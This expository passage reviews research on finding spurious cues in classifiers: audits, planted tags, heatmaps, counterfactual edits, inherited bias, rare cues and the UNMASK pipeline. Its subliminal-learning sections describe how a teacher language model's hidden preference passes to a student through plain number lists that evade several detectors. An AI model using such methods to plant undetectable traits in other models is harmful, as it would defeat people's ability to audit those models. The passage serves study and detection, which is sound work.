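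### Auditing recorded attributes

Medical images often come with labels of this kind, because hospitals record things like the site and the scanner. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a procedure that ranks such attributes before anyone trains a model. It scores each attribute on utility, which is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can recover the attribute from the image. The riskiest attributes score high on both. If sick patients nearly always go to one scanner, that scanner has high utility, but this matters little if its images look like every other scanner's. The two scores resemble the predictivity and availability that Hermann and colleagues separated in their experiments.

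*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier paper on the same approach, checked it against hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identifies artifacts that are almost invisible to people. But the approach can only rank attributes that someone recorded. If the records for a set of skin photos list the camera but not whether a ruler lies next to the mole, the audit can't flag the ruler. As with any dataset statistic, a high score shows only that a model might rely on the attribute.

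### Comparing the data with the model

A few cues can be isolated without labels. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four photo collections that researchers use to measure gender bias in models that handle both images and text. They reduced each photo to one cue and trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from that cue alone, a partial-input baseline for images. Men and women were equally common, so random guessing would score 50%.

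| Cue | What the classifier saw | Accuracy across the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | a list of detected objects | 70.6–81.3% |
| Background | the photo with the person blacked out | 58.3–66.3% |
| Colour | the photo shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels | 56.3–68.0% |
| Lighting | average brightness values on a similar grid | 49.9–60.1% |

They then altered each cue in the full photos and measured how much a model's bias score changed. For models that answer questions, this score is the difference in how often the model answers "yes" for men and for women to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. Changing the lighting had little effect. Masking objects and blurring backgrounds had much larger effects. Blurring backgrounds often had a larger effect than masking objects, although objects predict gender better.

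Across all models and benchmarks, the correlation between a cue's accuracy in the table and the shift in the bias score was 0.31 for question-answering models and 0.54 for CLIP models, which match images with captions. Cue accuracy therefore explains about 10% of the variation in the shift for question-answering models and 29% for CLIP models. The dataset statistic gives some indication of which cues matter, but it predicts a particular model's behavior poorly.

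Hirota and colleagues divide each change by the original gap, so a large percentage shift can reflect a small absolute change. A gap that grows from 0.01 to 0.03 has shifted by 200%, while one that grows from 0.10 to 0.12 has shifted by 20%. On one benchmark, the gap for the model Qwen2-VL shifted by 41% with 10% of the objects masked, 2% with 20% masked, and 69% with 30% masked. Qwen2-VL started as the least biased of the models ranked there, so small absolute changes were enough to produce large percentages.

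Hirota and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting a model's sensitivity along with its bias, but their example is less sensible. They would trust a model with a gap of 0.05 and a 10% shift over one with a gap of 0.03 and a 50% shift, even though the second model's gap would still be no larger than the first's after those shifts. The second gap could rise to 0.045 at most, and the first could fall only to 0.045.

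### Planting a tag

With ordinary photos, nobody knows how much a model really relies on each cue, so it is hard to say whether a test gave the right answer. Researchers get around this by planting a cue themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, wrote a "contamination function" that takes an image, its label and a cue, and returns the image with the cue added if the label calls for it. For example, it pastes the hospital tag "MGH" onto every hand X-ray from a child who hasn't reached puberty. Their other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They trained models on the altered images and checked that the models had picked up the cue:

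spurious score = P(model outputs the cue's class once the cue is added, given that it output another class before).

If a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to older age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. A model that relies moderately on a cue meets neither definition.

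The spurious score is a counterfactual test with an unusually clean edit, because the function that planted the tag also adds it for the test. Adebayo and colleagues used the score to establish whether a model relied on the tag, then asked whether common methods for explaining a model's predictions would find the tag too. Some of these methods draw a heatmap of the pixels that influenced a prediction, and others rank the training images by their influence on it. A method called TCAV measures how strongly the model responds to a concept that the user names.

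A heatmap that lights up over a tag is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar heatmaps were to an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to zero. For tagged hand X-rays, the spurious models' heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. The normal models' heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images, even though those models don't use the tag. In a dog-breed task, the ranges largely overlapped, at 0.71 to 0.88 for spurious models and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. With the blurred background, the heatmaps were unreliable even when the experimenters knew what to look for.

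### People who don't know about the cue

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group knew that there might be spurious cues and the other didn't. These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
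|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had a warning and used TCAV leaned towards rejecting the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know the cue. However, even without a warning, participants who saw heatmaps or TCAV results gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 out of 5, one point lower than the normal model, while those who saw only predictions rated the two models the same. A rating of 3 is still unlikely to stop anyone from deploying a faulty model.

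The explanations are most useful to people who already suspect the tag, but those people would do better to paste the tag onto some images and compute the spurious score.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

A single heatmap may look fine because the image does not contain the cue. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) therefore computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, so a person can look for groups where the model used something odd. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on five image datasets, mainly to see whether it could supply the cue labels that many repair methods need.

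Four of the datasets have a 1,000-image version in which the cue matches the label 98% of the time, so 10 images in each class break the pattern. In Squares, the simplest of the four, the task is to judge whether a small red square is bright or dark, and the cue is the brightness of the background. The model scored 97.5% on validation images with the same correlation, but 51.1% on a balanced test set.

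SpRAy worked well on Squares, where 82% to 100% of the images in each group had the right cue label. It did much worse on faces where a bolder watermark usually went with the label "smiling". Of the 30 unsmiling faces it put in the bold-watermark group, only 6 belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups.

Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, and they still got even these results only after trying many settings and drawing most of the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could repeat their successes. Their datasets are an especially hard test because so few images break the pattern, but a model is also most likely to learn a shortcut when exceptions are rare.

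### Generating a counterfactual image

Experimenters can also use the classifier to find an edit, by searching for a small change that flips its prediction and then inspecting the edited image to see what is different. Adjusting the pixels directly rarely helps, because faint noise that people can't see is often enough to flip the prediction. An image with such noise is called an adversarial example. To avoid this, researchers make the change inside an image generator, which is meant to produce only plausible pictures.

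Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers z₀ and a decoder D turns the list back into an image. For a classifier f, the procedure is:

1. Find the direction in which changing z₀ would raise f's output fastest. This is the gradient ∂f(D(z₀))/∂z.
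2. Step the opposite way, to z_λ = z₀ − λ ∂f(D(z₀))/∂z.
3. Decode the result and run f on it, adjusting λ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise.

If f detects smiles, the smile should fade. If the eyebrows also drop, f may be relying on eyebrows.

Many later methods use diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in small steps. An early method, described in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), adds some noise to a photo, then removes it while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the other class. Each edited image takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model.

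### Passing the image to another classifier

Looking through thousands of edited faces is slow, and people may overlook small changes. Cohen and colleagues automate this step by giving the image edited for one classifier to others that detect different attributes. They compute

relative change = (change in the other classifier's output) / (change in the first classifier's output).

If the edit lowers the smile score from 0.9 to 0.3 and the arched-eyebrow score from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A value near 1 means the two scores change by similar amounts, and a value near 0 means the eyebrow classifier barely responds to the edit.

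They applied this to classifiers for 40 facial attributes, trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photos. Being male and having a big nose are strongly correlated in the training labels, but the relative change between these two classifiers was low. Having a pointy nose and smiling are only weakly correlated, but the relative change was high. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model can be trained on correlated attributes without using the correlation, and can also link attributes that are not linked in its data. These results would give an example for each of the two mixed cells in the earlier two-by-two table.

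The pointy-nose result is less certain than it looks, because a smile changes the shape of the nose and the smile classifier may therefore respond to noses. An edit that only reshapes the nose would lower the smile score, even if the pointy-nose classifier doesn't use smiles. The 40 classifiers also share every layer except the last, which makes such overlap more likely. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and its opposite. If a cow classifier relies on beaches, but the beach classifier used to check it relies on cows, an edit that removes the beach leaves the beach score unchanged, so the relative change is zero.

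A check of the method used a planted cue. It added 0.3 times the eyebrow classifier's output to the smile classifier's output and left the training data unchanged. On an example photo, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This is about the easiest test possible, because the same eyebrow classifier was used both to plant the cue and to detect it.

A harder test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The table gives the relative change between a waterbird classifier and one that detects water. The last column gives the probability that the waterbird classifier ranks a random waterbird above a random landbird when the backgrounds are misleading.

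| Training method | Relative change | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO, which focuses on the groups with the most errors | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to early mistakes | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The models that respond less to water rank the birds better, as expected if the method works. Three models are too few to show how close the relationship is, and the autoencoder did not draw birds well.

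### Edits that flip a prediction without revealing the cue

A flipped prediction shows only that something in the edited image affects the classifier's output, and the edit can still be meaningless to a person. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that SCE, the strongest earlier method they tested, often flips a hair-colour classifier's prediction by painting masks and odd textures onto faces. Such edits can score well on standard quality measures, because the same texture may also fool the other classifiers used for scoring.

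An edit can also change too much. If blond hair, makeup and gender are correlated in the data, moving an image straight towards the other class may change all three, and the flipped prediction doesn't show which of them the classifier used. If the generator can't draw the cue, no edit will contain it.

Bender and colleagues try to change one concept at a time. Their method starts from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of images, which turns each image into a vector z. A "dictionary" supplies directions v in the same space, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The edit is

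z′ = z + δv,

where δ moves the concept to the highest or lowest value seen in a set of real images. A diffusion model then draws the new image. This needs no gradients, so on Squares it produces 47.8 edited images per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE. On microscope images of tissue, the rate is only 0.35 per second, about 17 times SCE's.

To judge the edits, Bender and colleagues used them to repair classifiers that relied on a cue. A teacher looks at each edit that flipped the prediction and decides whether the right answer really changed. If a face is still unsmiling but its watermark is bolder, the edit goes into the training data with the label "not smiling", and the classifier trains further. An edit that adds only a strange texture does little for the classifier, so it earns no credit. The table shows how much of the remaining error this removed on balanced test images:

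| Dataset | Planted or strengthened cue | New method | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | 77.0% | 90.6% |
| Blond hair | gender | 35.5% | 23.4% |
| Tumour tissue | hospital | 35.0% | 22.2% |

SCE does better on Squares, where the cue and the real feature are in different parts of the image. Its other two results come from single runs, and the new method's results for tissue varied a lot between runs, so only the advantage for blond hair is fairly clear.

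This kind of repair is promising for unknown cues, because the teacher has to recognise a smile but needs no information about watermarks. In these experiments, however, the teacher was a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation, and the researchers could make such data only because they knew the cue.

### Searching a dictionary for cues

The other three of the six datasets test whether the method can find a cue without guidance on where to look. Bender and colleagues rank the directions in a dictionary by how often moving along each one flips the classifier's prediction. A linear approximation of the classifier first predicts which edits will cause a flip. The diffusion model then generates the edited images, the real classifier labels them, and the foundation model checks that the intended concept changed in the right direction.

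One test used photos of fireboats and lifeboats, filtered so that a jet of water indicated a fireboat. The approximation predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, the most of any of the 6,144 directions. Of these, 109 changed the real classifier's answer and 92 passed the final check. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 passed. Without drawing the images and running the real classifier on them, an analyst would have wasted time on "hertfordshire". The final check confirms that the intended concept changed, but not that everything else stayed the same.

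### Cues that nobody planted

A method that misses a planted cue has clearly failed. Success is harder to interpret, because experimenters plant cues that they can name, add and remove. A method that finds nine of ten planted cues may miss more or fewer than one in ten unknown cues, because the planted cues aren't a random sample of the cues that models use.

Planted cues also tend to be unnaturally strong. Jeanneret and colleagues criticise earlier tests in which every man smiled and no woman did, because attributes in real photos are correlated to many different degrees. They propose comparing the changes in the edited images with the correlations in the labels:

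Correlation Difference = Σ |correlation in the labels − correlation in the edits|,

summed over all attributes. Lower is better, and their method scored 2.30 against 2.36 for an older one. But this measure assumes that the classifier uses each correlation as strongly as it appears in the data. If a classifier ignores the link between being male and having a big nose, as Cohen and colleagues' results suggest, an accurate edit would leave the nose alone and get a worse score for it.

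Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy could group images by features they hadn't planted. It sometimes grouped tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and happened to occur in only one class, and it often grouped the blond-hair photos by background colour. Both features may have been real shortcuts, but they counted against SpRAy because the study scored it on the planted cues. Nobody had labelled the bars or the backgrounds, so Delzer and Bender couldn't measure how well the models did without them.

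Bender and colleagues searched for cues in a classifier trained on unaltered photos to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. They found graffiti, which other researchers had already reported, and rail tracks, which were new. Moving along the "tracks" direction produced 40 flips that passed every check. But many of these edits redrew the whole scene, often as an empty track with no car, so the classifier may have been responding to the missing passenger car as much as to the rails. Retraining on the edits raised average accuracy across the four combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. This gain is small and based on few images. The test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the original classifier misclassified one of each.

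Now that someone has identified rails as the cue, an experimenter could run a cleaner test by pasting rails into photos of passenger cars, without altering the cars, and computing the spurious score.

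## Patterns that are inherited, too rare to count, or unreadable in the data

An analyst who suspects that rails are a cue can label them in every photo and count them, but for some patterns even complete labels would not help. A model can inherit a bias from earlier training, learn a cue from three images out of 60,000, or learn a preference from text in which people can't detect it. Researchers found these patterns mainly by training a second model that differed in one respect and comparing the two.

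### Biases from an earlier round of training

Image classifiers, like text classifiers, often go through two rounds of training. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, asked whether a bias from the first round survives when the second dataset gives it no support. In one experiment the task was to tell old faces from young ones, using these numbers of photos:

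| | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Second dataset | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The odds ratio between "male" and "old" is 16 in the first dataset and exactly 1 in the second. After training on both, the model was still more likely to call men old and women young. A control model whose first dataset was also balanced was less sensitive to gender. Both models had the same second dataset, so the difference must come from the first. This result falls in the bottom left cell of the earlier two-by-two table, where counting finds no correlation in the latest training data but the model still relies on the cue.

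A linear classifier shows how a bias can survive. If w is its list of weights, x an image and y the label (0 or 1), each training step changes the weights by

Δw ∝ (y − σ(w · x)) x.

Every change to the weights is a multiple of some training image, so a pixel that is zero in every image of the second dataset keeps the weight it had before. More generally, if there are fewer images than pixels, some directions in the weights never change. The balanced set of faces is harder to explain. It contains men, so a model that calls young men old makes mistakes there that training should correct, but evidently the correction was incomplete.

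Salman and colleagues also planted a cue by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photos in ImageNet, a large collection that developers often use for the first round of training. The second dataset had no squares. They added the square to test images and measured how often this turned a correct answer into a wrong one. It did so more often if the first dataset had contained squares, but the number of squares made no clear difference. Computing the correlation in the first dataset therefore could not have predicted how much of the bias would carry over.

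The number of layers retrained mattered more. The bias was weaker when the second round of training changed all layers than when it changed only the last one, and most of the other network designs tested resisted it better in that setting. Scattering squares at random across the second dataset removed the bias if all layers could change, but not if only the last one could.

This can happen without anyone planting a pattern. An ordinary ImageNet model tends to classify a yellow circle as "tennis ball" and a wire mesh as "chain-link fence". CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, has neither class. Salman and colleagues pasted these patterns onto CIFAR-10 test images. The predictions of models pretrained on ImageNet shifted heavily towards particular classes, while those of models trained on CIFAR-10 alone did not. The edited images showed that the pretrained models relied on the patterns,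 and the comparison with the other models showed that this reliance came from ImageNet.

"Spurious correlation" describes the face experiment well, as long as one says that the correlation is in the first dataset. The term doesn't fit the yellow circle, for which "inherited reliance" would be more accurate. In ImageNet, a yellow circle is reasonable evidence of a tennis ball, and nothing suggests that it correlates with any class in CIFAR-10. The model has probably kept a detector for yellow circles, and the new last layer happens to connect it to one of the ten classes.

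Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with almost no loss in performance. The face experiment suggests that equal numbers in the fine-tuning data may not be enough, so the finished model still needs testing.

### A cue in three training images

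*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines how few training examples it takes for a network to learn a spurious correlation. It cites an earlier study in which a classifier's training set included a photo of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the classifier became more likely to label anyone photographed against pink as "Tony Blair".

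They used three standard image datasets with 50,000 or 60,000 training images and ten classes each. They picked a class, added a pattern to a few of its training images, and trained five networks for each setting. Then they added the pattern to test images. Their "spurious score", which differs from the one Adebayo and colleagues used, is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 0.1.

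Random noise spread over the whole image had the strongest effect. The score was significantly higher with three marked training images than with none in all six plotted combinations of dataset and class. Smaller patterns generally had weaker effects. Accuracy on unedited test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% for all the CIFAR-10 networks, so measuring accuracy on an ordinary test set would not have revealed the effect.

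Counting gives no warning either. With two equally likely labels, a cue that occurs k times and always has the same label gets a z-statistic of

z = (1 − 0.5) / √(0.25/k) = √k.

| Occurrences, all with one label | z | Chance that all would have that label by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1 in 34 million |

For a vocabulary the size of SNLI's, the Bonferroni correction requires a z of about 5, so the cue would need 25 occurrences with no exceptions.

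With ten classes, the formula gives 3√k for k images, so three images score 5.2. That score is high enough to pass, but the z-statistic is unreliable for such small counts. The exact probability that three images would all belong to a given class by chance is 1 in 1,000, well above the correction's threshold of 1 in 2.8 million.

The test is working properly here, since three images are too few to establish an association. But training has no significance threshold. Suppose a pixel in the linear classifier above is zero in all but three of 60,000 images. Those three can increase the pixel's weight, and the other 59,997 have no effect on it, because each change is multiplied by the pixel's value. So rare cues can be learned, and inherited ones can persist, because the rest of the data doesn't counteract them. Yang and colleagues find that a simplified linear model's reliance on a pattern jumps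 as soon as the share of examples containing it rises above zero, provided the pattern stands out from the normal variation in those pixels.

Anything that opposes the weight should therefore help. Penalizing large weights and adding random noise to the training images each lowered the spurious score with little loss of accuracy, but neither eliminated it. Two methods meant to make a network forget particular examples were ineffective.

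Noise patterns are unnatural, so Yang and colleagues also used ordinary photos of objects in different surroundings. They removed every photo with a certain background, such as autumn scenery, from the training set and put back a few that all showed one kind of object, such as airplanes. Then they counted how many photos of other objects in autumn scenery the network labeled as airplanes. Putting back ten photos made a significant difference in five of nine trials. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce less than one such result on average. The four trials without a significant difference suggest that natural backgrounds are harder to learn from a handful of examples than planted noise.

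This last experiment compared networks trained with and without the ten photos, so it intervened on the training data instead of editing images. Both methods work only for a cue that someone already suspects, and a large dataset contains a huge number of details that occur three times.

This is a spurious correlation because the cue always appears with the same class and the task gives no reason to use it. When only one image is marked, one could equally say that the network has memorised a detail of that image.

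### A preference passed on through numbers

A person who looked at the yellow square or the autumn leaves could at least see the cue. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which nobody could, and called it subliminal learning. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Give a language model a hidden instruction such as "You love owls". This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
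3. Take a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, and fine-tune it on the lists. This copy is the student.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names owls more than it did before. The experimenters also train a control student on lists the model wrote without the instruction. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* and extended it to politicians. After training on 10,000 answers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, a version of the Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The two students differed only in which teacher had written their numbers, so the numbers must have carried the preference.

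The effect is real but varies with the model and the training method. In the same study, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that favored those animals, and a model called Ministral hardly changed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the weights.

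The wording around the question also matters. One of their students, trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it. An auditor who tested this student without the instruction could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### Searches that found nothing

According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), Cloud and colleagues tried to find the preference in the lists of numbers by asking other language models to judge them and by putting hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's prompt. Neither method identified the animal. Hadley and Gultepe also found no trace of it in the original model's activations while it read the lists. They did find a trace in the gradients, which show how training on the lists would change the model, when the teacher's preference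 came from a vector added to its activations, but not when it came from an instruction.

van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell lists by a panda-loving teacher from control lists. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random list of the first kind above a random list of the second, was 0.53, and guessing would give 0.50. They conclude that the two kinds of list can't be meaningfully separated.

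That is true of single lists but may not be true of the dataset. If the classifier's scores are roughly normally distributed and the lists are independent, adding up the scores of k lists gives

AUC for k lists = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one list)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.53 for one list becomes 0.66 for 30 lists and 0.99 for 1,000, and the student trains on 10,000. So a difference that is invisible in any one list could be obvious in the whole set, unless the 0.53 was itself an accident.

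### Why the starting model matters

Students acquire the teacher's preference mainly when they start from the same weights as the teacher, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. If the numbers spelled out "cat" in a code that any reader could learn, any student should pick up the preference. They compared Qwen with another model, OLMo. For each of ten traits, they measured the average change that the hidden instruction makes to a model's activations, then added that change to the model without giving it the instruction. This helped a model predict lists it had written under the instruction, but made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists. The signal in the numbers therefore seems to depend largely on weights that the teacher and student share.

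A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) put it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. For squared error the argument is short. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + d, where d is small, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on some input change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, and a training step changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and d is

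d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative and is zero only if the two models give the same outputs. The input can be about anything, including numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has its own matrix K, and the overlap becomes (Kd) · (Jd), which can be positive or negative.

The theorem shows why subliminal learning is possible, but it doesn't predict when it will happen. It covers a single small training step and a teacher with altered weights, whereas most experiments take many steps and bias the teacher with an instruction. A student can also move slightly towards the teacher without changing what it says about owls. The theorem applies equally when all the weights are trained, yet this produced no preference in the experiments by Nief and colleagues or by Blank and colleagues.

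Researchers still dispute the mechanism in real language models. Blank and colleagues argue that the hidden instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the effect almost disappeared. But Hadley and Gultepe, who used different models, couldn't reproduce the preference by training such a vector on lists from an instructed teacher. When they also added random noise to the shared weights before making the teacher and the student, the student's shift became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. This suggests that the link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of the weights, although they tried only one version of the experiment.

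### Searches that found the signal

Simple counting can find a trace of a teacher's trait with a good comparison set. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, collected 24,576 answers from each teacher and from a matched neutral one, then looked for characters that the teacher over-used at a given position in both halves of the data. Teachers with a hidden instruction over-used at least one character in 84 of 96 combinations of trait and format for a Qwen model, and in 47 of 96 for a Llama model. For example, a teacher told to love slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. The test detected nothing for teachers whose preference came from fine-tuning.

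A student may not be learning from the digit that its teacher over-uses. When Kim and Choi banned the over-used character, another over-used character appeared in 102 of the 131 cases. They then applied a much wider ban and trained students on number lists from two teachers, one that preferred ravens and one that preferred snails. The teachers' character frequencies were still 81% as different as before, but the students' acquired preference fell to a quarter of its previous size. Making the teachers' numbers equally large on average did not reduce the preference at all. Kim and Choi had to retrain students to find out which differences mattered, because the counts alone could not have shown this.

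Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used a model's own probabilities. The method takes the version of the model from before its training as a chat assistant and computes

log P(list given an assistant that loves owls) − log P(list given an assistant that loves trains).

The AUC was 0.62 for one list and 0.96 for 30 lists, close to the 0.95 that the formula above predicts. Two chat models asked which teacher had written the lists reached only 0.61 and 0.68. The method was weaker at telling owl lists from lists written without a hidden instruction (0.70), and it requires someone to think of owls first.

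Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) remove that requirement in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They search for the instruction that makes the lists most probable under the original model. With unlimited, unfiltered data, that would be the teacher's real instruction. In practice, 18 of the 20 instructions they recovered named the right animal, while seven standard search methods never did.

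The search also found the animal in lists that two Llama models wrote, even though students trained on those lists barely changed. These datasets belong in the top right cell of the two-by-two table, since the data contain the pattern but the trained model doesn't use it. Finding a pattern with a better detector therefore doesn't show whether it affected the student.

Other methods examine the student. Egan and colleagues use one teacher to write datasets for several unrelated tasks. They then fine-tune a copy of the same model on each dataset and look for the change in weights that is most consistent across the copies. When they exaggerated this change, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers. This method doesn't require guessing the trait, but it requires several rounds of retraining. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and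 colleagues (2026) identified nearly every student's trait from that student's weights alone.

### Whether this is a spurious correlation

"Spurious correlation" is a misleading name for what happens when a student model picks up its teacher's favourite animal from number lists. A correlation needs something that varies, and every list in the student's training set comes from the same teacher. The preference shows up only in a comparison with a second dataset. A counterfactual test also has no cue to edit when someone asks the student for its favourite animal, because the question contains no numbers. Retraining on another teacher's lists and changing the starting model provided the comparisons that exposed the effect.

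A student can pick up the topic of its teacher's preference without the feeling attached to it. Amjith and colleagues changed the teacher's instruction from loving cats to hating them. Students of the cat-hating teacher still named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model, so they had mostly picked up the topic. The feeling did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 3% of answers when the teacher hated it and 65% when the teacher loved it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can shift more towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait alone may miss the effect.

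Subliminal learning can also pass on reliance on a specific cue. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that switched to French after a female name. Students learned this habit from number sequences that contained neither names nor French. One version of the experiment used 90,000 sequences along with the teacher's probabilities for each next symbol, and another used 4.5 million sequences alone. A counterfactual test that swaps a male name for a female one in the prompt could expose the habit. The cue's PMI, z-statistic and odds ratio are all undefined because female names never occur in the student's training data.

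## A pipeline that applies both tests

Unlike the female names in that last experiment, most cues occur in the model's training data, so it makes sense to count them there first and then edit inputs to find out which candidates the model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava automate both steps, in this order, in UNMASK. Language models propose the patterns and write the edits, and a full run on MNLI costs about ten dollars.

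### From 625 proposals to ten patterns

UNMASK starts with 5,000 MNLI training examples, about 1% of the dataset. GPT-4o reads them in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for each example. For instance, "Negation in the hypothesis" returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words such as "no", "never" and "isn't". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code fits its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it doesn't.

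Code takes almost no compute to run on a whole dataset and always gives the same answer. It can also express patterns that a list of single words can't, such as a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as its premise.

Removing faulty code and duplicates left 172 of the 625 proposals, which gives 516 pairs of pattern and label to test across the three labels. UNMASK uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of a table at least as lopsided as the observed one if pattern and label were unrelated. Unlike the z-statistic, it is reliable for small counts. On 70% of the examples, a pair must pass the test after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It must then pass again on the other 30%. The pipeline ranks the remaining pairs by odds ratio, by how many of the label's examples have the pattern, and by how often the label is right when the pattern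 is present, and keeps the top ten.

### From patterns to edits

Before making edits, UNMASK runs a quick check on examples where the pattern suggests the wrong label. For negation, these are pairs that have a negated hypothesis but aren't contradictions. If the model answers "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on examples without negation, UNMASK moves the pattern to the next stage.

All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, so the screen filtered out nothing. It may be too easy to pass. A neutral pair with a negated hypothesis probably resembles a contradiction in other ways too, and a model's mistakes will tend to fall on such pairs.

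GPT-4o then edits examples that have both the pattern and its usual label. It has to remove the pattern and keep the label correct. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without knowing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, UNMASK computes

Δp = P(label given the edited example) − P(label given the original).

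The pipeline labels a pattern "exploited" if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

### What BERT and RoBERTa used

The drops in this table are averages over three BERT models trained with different random seeds. The verdicts in the last two columns were the same for every seed.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | BERT's drop (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
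|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| Over half of the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | yes | yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times the premise's length | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
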